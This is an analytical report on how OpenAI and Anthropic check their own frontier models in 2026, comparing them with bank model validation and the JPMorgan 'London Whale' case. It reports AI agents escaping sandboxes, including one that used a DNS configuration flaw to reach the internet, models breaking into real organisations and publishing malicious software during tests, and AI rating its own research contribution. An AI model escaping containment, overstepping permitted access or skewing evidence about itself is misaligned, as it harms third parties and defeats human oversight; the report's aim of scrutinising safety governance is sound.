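The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers, 27 days after its first warning.

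So the test results did delay OpenAI's training, and OpenAI told the public about them before it had to. It is less clear that they restricted OpenAI in the way its framework described. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the August pause covered only part of the work. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still preparing the new version in August, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. The new safeguards may be very good, but outsiders have no easy way to tell whether OpenAI based them on what a Critical model requires or on what it could build in four weeks.

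The second decision followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a network block and gained limited internet access. It used a flaw in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses for computers. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's own account as reported in a Chinese news article, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This pause is somewhat better evidence than the August one, since there seems to have been no outside victim to raise the alarm.

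The report also describes a system called Control Room that lets OpenAI stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Outside evaluators who visit or read logs afterwards cannot act that fast, so in-house staff have a large advantage in stopping something that is already going wrong, whether or not they are independent.

The third decision is the strongest evidence, because OpenAI's own staff found a problem before release and the company gave up a launch over it. In late September Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to safeguards against misuse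 after release. These fill a gap, because the framework's routine tests came before release and the July attack happened during testing.

News reports attributed all three decisions to OpenAI as a whole and did not establish whether the board committee ordered any of them. Under the framework, leadership makes the final decision on a release, so it seems most likely that executives heard a warning from their own staff and agreed with it.

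After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It is not public how far up the company the researchers' views had reached, and a company cannot adopt every precaution its researchers would like. Still, OpenAI acted on this internal safety judgement only after the harm had happened.

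### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI fired three safety researchers a few days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation and was campaigning for developers to avoid designs that hide a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning people can read to see what a model is doing. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development so that safety work can catch up.

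The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's design, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak. Security staff later called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood who had helped METR read the logs of the attack. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt denies that he leaked confidential information to The Information.

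The researchers say the real reason they were fired was their dealings with outsiders, or their safety work more generally, but they do not all report the same explanation from the company. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak wrote that managers told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies the implication that he leaked secrets. He told the Journal that he had permission to discuss his proposal on chain of thought with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it.

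Wang, by contrast, says the company gave her a reason unrelated to outside evaluators. It told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, which she believes was a pretext. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In the statement that Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders wrote that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told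 the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem. It has not said publicly what any of them disclosed, or to whom.

These accounts overlap more than either side admits, since Korbak could have been doing his job through a channel the company had not approved. Much of the dispute is then about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls them clear, while the researchers wrote in their letter that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was making up policy as it went. If the researchers are right, OpenAI fired people for breaking rules it had not yet set. If OpenAI is right about the further breach, it may have had no choice, since any company would fire staff who gave away its most valuable designs.

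The case also has a precedent in OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, over an alleged leak in April 2024. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and is openly sceptical of OpenAI, treats such cases as a reason to doubt the company's version, though he concedes that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to keep quiet. His better argument concerns OpenAI's reply to the researchers' letter, which asked the company to let outside assessors work inside it, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. OpenAI strongly agreed, but it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so outsiders can learn very little from its agreement.

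A reader can assess the teams' independence without deciding who is telling the truth. An employee who had to judge in September how frankly to talk to METR now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not exactly why. The researchers' letter reported that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worried that staff would be too afraid to be truthful with auditors. The three have an obvious interest in saying this. But the firings would discourage staff from speaking even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because employees act on what they believe could get them fired.

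Chief auditors can't be removed without the board's approval, and that protection would have helped here. None of the three held such a post, and giving a whole department the same protection would be excessive. But OpenAI already had a committee outside its management that could have reviewed the evidence in confidence and said whether the dismissals were justified. Neither side's public account mentions such a review before the firings. The researchers wrote to the committee afterwards.

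### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, which would be unfair competition, and that the testing itself is a public nuisance. The state wants an injunction, the profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

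Several of the allegations concern the company's internal checks:

- OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went on testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.
- In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped.
- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than it had disclosed publicly.
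- It answered subpoenas with little more than public material and some redacted messages.
- It discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the state and would continue to. In these published replies, he did not address the claim that OpenAI broke its own policies.

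"Ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If OpenAI missed the signs, its detection rate was too low, and better monitoring would help. If someone saw them and nothing happened, the problem is the reporting rate, and better monitoring alone would not fix it. It is unclear from that passage of the complaint which happened. The figure of 80, if accurate, is more telling because OpenAI supplied the count itself. It would mean that the company's staff identified, at least in hindsight, dozens of incidents that the public had not heard about. However, these were reports of lost control, and most may have been minor.

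Bonta also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while experimenting with them. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because testers have to remove protections to learn what a model can do, and the framework requires it. The stronger objection is that OpenAI ran models without those protections in an environment they could escape.

The suit also raises doubts about the 2025 settlement. Bonta's office accepted the Safety and Security Committee as a safeguard about a year earlier, but is now suing the foundation the committee belongs to and blaming the July attack on a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. An attorney general's complaint presents one side's case, with facts chosen to support it, but one of the two officials who approved the arrangement evidently does not think it was enough.

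### Whether a team that stopped one release is independent

The stopped release of GPT-6.1 Astra does not prove that OpenAI's safety staff are independent. The invented figures used earlier for a skilled team, which finds 80% of serious problems, give a rough idea of how much it should count. With those figures, a reader who thinks the team is equally likely to be free or under pressure would put the risk after a clean report at 11.1%.

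Then the company makes the costly decision to shelve a dangerous model. This would happen 80% of the time with a free team and 20% of the time with a team under pressure, so the chance that the team is free rises from 50% to 80%. The next clean report leaves a risk of 7.4%.

But pressure varies from month to month. OpenAI shelved its model about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when lawmakers and the press were watching closely and another escape would have been a disaster for the company. In a month like that, even a team that normally gets a quarter of its findings through might get 80% through. A team under pressure would then be nearly as likely to stop a release (64%) as a free one (80%). A stopped release should therefore raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the team is free only to 56%, and a clean report in a quieter month still leaves a risk of 10.4%, hardly better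 than before.

A stopped release is evidence of influence, which is valuable and which Google's and Microsoft's ethics teams mostly lacked. Independence requires that findings have the same effect when executives do not want to hear them. OpenAI has one body designed for that situation, the Safety and Security Committee, but no public evidence establishes that it has ever halted a release against the leadership's wishes. It may never have needed to. Another possible reason is that the committee sees what executives and staff choose to bring to it, and in October the staff learned that they could lose their jobs over how they handled information.

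OpenAI could settle part of this question with fairly little effort, because under its framework it already documents the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasons. Without revealing secrets about model design, it could publish how often the group advised against a release, how often the leadership overruled it and what the board committee did next. After a few years, outsiders would have a reporting rate to examine instead of a single stopped release.

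## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first AI developer to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

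The policy was meant to commit executives, before any particular launch was at stake, to acting on certain test results. A tester who found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would not have to argue that this mattered, because the company had already said so in public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

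A promise like that should raise the reporting rate, since executives who overrule the testers would be breaking it publicly. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it. By July 2026 it had published nine versions.

### Four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains four thresholds, each describing a capability that would call for stronger protection.

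- Known chemical and biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- New chemical and biological weapons: a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design such a weapon.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
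- Automated research and development (R&D): AI can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or speed it up dramatically, in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

The R&D threshold has mattered most in 2026. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

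At double the rate, one year brings two years of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double the rate then brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic compares its progress with progress made without significant help from AI, so its staff have to estimate how fast the company would have moved without its own product. It revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision addressed a hard case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down equally, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold because the two effects could keep cancelling out. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

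### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic had already loosened some rules after breaking them. In October 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and reported four lapses. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which can make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal in every case. It also relaxed two of the rules involved, doubling the interval between rounds of testing to six months and replacing a fixed safety margin in the tests with a more general requirement. The lapses were minor, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic reported them.

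Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, changed the central promise.

| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy it | Anthropic assesses whether the benefits justify the risk, and promises a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Protections for future models | Defined safety levels, each with required controls | A strong argument that the risk is low, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |
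| Plans | Outlines of future safeguards, which Anthropic called non-binding | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments |
| Published evidence | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months on all publicly deployed models and some internal ones |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the R&D threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until it can make that argument too.

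If one careless competitor is close behind, the first promise does not apply because Anthropic lacks a clear lead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor is careful. Whether Anthropic has to wait therefore depends on the least careful developer, which can also lower the standard under OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

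Anthropic made the change on the grounds that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models.

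Critics respond that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had hurt the company much, so nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept it, and people now have a reason to trust its other pledges less.

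GovAI defends the change with qualifications. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice, but that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. The point about honesty seems right, because outsiders who believe an empty pledge are worse off than outsiders who have no pledge. But if Anthropic would not have kept the old pledge, that pledge gave outsiders less assurance between 2023 and 2026 than it appeared to.

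Version 3.0 removed much of the policy's power to stop a release but increased what Anthropic publishes. That could be a reasonable trade if the published reports are candid, so it matters who writes and approves them.

### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's own specialists draft each report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should continue. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board, receive the report after that decision.

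The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints that someone has broken it, a combination that accountants would call a self-review threat.

Anthropic's channel for reporting non-compliance gives some protection against that threat. Staff can report anonymously, and they can go to an executive who does not answer to the officer. At least one director must receive any complaint about the officer. Anthropic has to investigate reports, update the board every quarter and tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It promises not to retaliate, and it lets employees ask informally about a possible breach before they make a formal report. The option to ask first is useful, since three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in October in a dispute over what the rules allowed.

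The channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks Anthropic followed the policy but the policy was too weak cannot use it. That employee can still speak publicly, because Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and Anthropic relies on them to object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance got the full version. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive.

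The Trust consists of five people with no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. They had advised Anthropic as outside counsel, so their account is a friendly one. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined it. Anthropic also says the Trust can remove directors it has chosen.

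OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the Trust mostly has to act through the directors it chooses, which makes it too slow to act on a late warning. The Trust has a direct veto only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers already create, because both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. Commercial pressure would be greatest in that situation, so the veto applies where it should. However, Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals is a large enough part of the justification to require the Trust's approval.

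In April 2026 the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and said it should do so next time.

### Where Anthropic grades itself

In its February 2026 roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for breaking through its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as the outside hackers the company pays for finding them through its bug bounty. The deadline was 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, and completed the goal on 6 October.

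The goal is sensible and has a real benchmark, which most corporate safety targets lack. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed and ran the comparison, and announced the pass. Anthropic also lists the goal among the measures it plans to have in place at the R&D threshold, so a generous grade would count there too.

Another example is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which attempts to measure how much of the company's research its models carry out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. If the models misjudge the work in the same way every month, the rise is still informative even if the level is wrong. If the raters changed over that period, the rise is less reliable too.

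In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic itself warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Claude's ratings of its own contribution are an early and fairly mild case of this problem.

The most important grade is Anthropic's verdict on the R&D threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required more subjective judgement than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's account changed in the autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The estimate for September comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

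| 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | The speed-up was less than a factor of 2, in a report covering the period to 15 July |
| September | The speed-up was at least 1.5, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened (share prospectus) |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
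| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The day before the last of these, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. Counting expected progress also makes sense for a safety rule, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof acts too late.

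But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. On 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, had promised a week earlier to publish a report on where Anthropic stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

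So the verdict first became public in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. It is also unclear which verdict would have served the company better. Crossing the threshold brings safety duties and bad publicity, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. But investors may welcome news that progress has doubled.

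### What METR found in the Risk Reports

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done most of the outside reviews of these documents. It began with a practice run in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the equivalent report for Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

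The May review was much more critical. METR (2026) concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey about using the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

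In a small survey, an absence of "yes" answers can mislead. Suppose that 20 randomly chosen employees are asked whether the model could do a researcher's job, and none says yes. The true share of employees who think so could still be as high as 14%, because a sample of 20 would then contain no "yes" about one time in twenty (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05). If only 19 of the 20 had answered, the evidence would be slightly weaker.

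METR rejected Anthropic's argument but nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported that conclusion. With only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Readers who look only at METR's conclusion would wrongly think the outside check had fully confirmed the in-house one.

The disagreement over the August report was narrower and concerned a single number. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated that the report's own figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner. "Less than a factor of 2" is accurate, but it suggests a wider gap from the threshold than the figures support, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

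METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's estimate for October, from a longer review inside the company, had an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 on benchmark scores. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

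Anthropic's control over what METR could publish also narrowed. For a short review of the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this and stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed any conclusions. For the R&D review two weeks later, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. The second arrangement is much better, because under the first Anthropic could have vetoed a review without readers knowing that it existed.

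The policy's requirement for outside review also has a gap. Anthropic must commission a full review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information a reader would need. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the R&D threshold. Anthropic concluded that no review was required for its February and August reports, so METR reviewed them because Anthropic chose to invite it. It is unclear how the rule applies now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on its overall progress, without naming a model that crossed it.

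### The hacking incidents and the delayed model

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Either staff missed the breaches or the company was slow to disclose them. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

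In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The distinction matters because misalignment is one of the policy's four thresholds and misconfiguration is not. A faulty setup explains how the models could reach real organisations but not why they attacked them, though they may have taken the targets for part of the exercise. A company with a model to sell has an obvious reason to prefer misconfiguration as the explanation, and an outside investigator would have been better placed to choose between the two.

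The incidents did lead Anthropic to stop some work, though, as at OpenAI, the pause came after the damage. Anthropic announced in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models learn by trial and reward.

Anthropic's decisions in November are different, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted the main one. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait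 14 days before using that model in research on its successors. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The 18,000 fixes show that in-house checks can find many flaws, but not how serious those flaws were or how many remain. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up time for safety, and Amodei considers six weeks a lot in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It is weaker evidence that the policy constrains the company, because nothing in the policy clearly required the delay. Anthropic plans to extend the delay if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January, and under the policy Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision.

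## Independent model checkers inside banks, and the proposal to copy them

Bank rules are designed to separate the kinds of jobs that Anthropic combines in its Responsible Scaling Officer. A bank's "models" are calculations, such as an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. A trading desk benefits from a model that makes its trades look safe, because the desk can then trade more and the bank can hold less capital, the money that regulators make it keep to absorb losses. AI developers have a similar interest in tests that make a new system look harmless.

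In 2012, US capital rules required banks to validate the models behind their capital figures, and people independent of those who built and ran the models had to do or review that work. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes this rule and details how independent checking failed at the country's largest bank.

### Effective challenge

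The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had described good checking more fully in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people criticise a model and can get it changed.

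The guidance breaks this down into incentives, competence and influence. Checkers have the right incentives if they neither built the model nor use it, have no stake in whether it passes, and earn their pay and promotion through the quality of their criticism. They need to understand both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. The developer can help them but can't be their only source. To have influence, they need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems, and a boss senior enough to get those problems fixed. Control staff should also be able to restrict a model's use.

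Influence is hard to judge from an organisation chart, so the supervisors suggested looking at actual cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or how it used one. OpenAI could publish a record of similar cases for its Safety Advisory Group.

Validators examine a model's design, monitor it in use and back-test it by comparing its forecasts with what happened. If a model predicts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on 5% of trading days, a year should contain 12 or 13 such days. Thirty would mean the model understates the risk, and none would suggest that it overstates it. AI developers can't back-test forecasts of catastrophe this way, so their checkers have to rely much more on the quality of the reasoning behind them.

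The bank's internal auditors then check whether the validators have the skill, the standing and "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies". They don't repeat the validation.

In April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve announced the change in a covering letter, and the OCC announced the withdrawal of its own copy in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of 17 April keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which checkers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. But it no longer covers how to pay them or their authority to restrict a model. The guidance lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before anyone has validated it, if the bank gives more attention to the model's limits and considers extra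 controls.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or leads to unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. Proposals for AI developers to copy the banks therefore need to specify whether they mean the new guidance or the stricter version, which is no longer in force.

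### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, which work roughly like insurance. One side pays a premium, and the other pays out if a company goes bankrupt or defaults on a loan. The net face value of these positions grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The trades were large enough to disturb world credit markets, and the press speculated about a "London Whale" before anyone publicly identified the bank.

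JPMorgan limited the office's risk partly through value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary conditions. The bank calculated it by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the past 264 trading days. The limit was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank.

In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The most direct way to do that is to hold fewer risky assets. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, sent his boss a plan to cut the figure by $13 billion, with about $7 billion coming from changes to the models and $2 billion from reducing the holdings. The model changes included a new VaR model, which was estimated to reduce the figure by $0.5 billion.

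Martin-Artajo had asked Patrick Hagan, the office's senior quantitative analyst, to build it. Hagan had a doctorate in applied mathematics and had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, but he had never designed a VaR model. He finished it in two months and told Senate investigators that he had felt "rushed". In a paper on its sister model, he described the method as conservative and likely to produce higher figures, but the new model's figures were typically about 20% lower than the old one's. He couldn't explain exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

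The office did have an argument for replacing the old model. By Hagan's account, the bank should have lost more than its VaR on at least five days in 100, but it had not done so once in the previous year. If the days were independent, a correct model would produce a year with no such losses about three times in a million (0.95 to the power of 250). That is good evidence that the old figures were too high for that year's markets, but it doesn't establish how far to lower them, or that a calm year is a guide to the next one. SR 11-7 also warns about this kind of complaint, noting that users rarely challenge a model whose errors help them.

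### The pressure on the reviewers

On 16 January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits, and the bank stayed over for four days. Instead of telling the traders to sell, the office's risk managers assured their superiors that a better model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44% to $57 million and end the breach.

The new model needed approval from a separate Model Review Group. On 23 January Martin-Artajo forwarded one of these messages to Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The same day Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until 31 January, by which time the office expected to have its new model. Each replied "I approve". Dimon later told investigators that he could normally make such decisions in seconds, relying on his risk staff.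 The reviewers therefore had eight days before the higher limit expired, and rejecting the model would have put the bank back in breach.

The model went into use in late January. JPMorgan's own task force later found some evidence that the group had sped up its review under pressure, and thought the group "may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws". Normally the bank would have run the new model alongside the old one for several months and investigated the differences.

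The new model cut the portfolio's reported VaR by half. The bank did not lower the limit to match, so the traders could take more risk before reaching it. Using the 44% estimate, a portfolio with a VaR of about $102 million under the old model had one of $57 million under the new. If VaR rises in proportion to size, the traders could have made the portfolio two-thirds larger before reaching the $95 million limit. Its VaR under the old model would then have been about $170 million.

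Months later the bank found that the model depended on people typing in data by hand and contained formula and calculation errors. On 10 May it withdrew the model and brought back the old one. The bank had reported losses of $2 billion on the portfolio by May, and by the end of the year the losses had reached at least $6.2 billion. Regulators in the US and Britain fined JPMorgan a total of about $1 billion in the autumn of 2013.

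### The warnings that did arrive

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and loss advisories in the first four months of 2012. One measure estimated how much the portfolio would lose if the price of credit insurance moved slightly. It was over its limit from 6 January until the bank replaced the limit in May, and by mid-April it was more than 1,000% over.

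The bank's central quantitative team also estimated extreme losses over a year. In February its estimate was $6.3 billion, which staff in the investment office called "garbage". The estimate came so close to the final loss partly by luck, but it was certainly the right order of magnitude.

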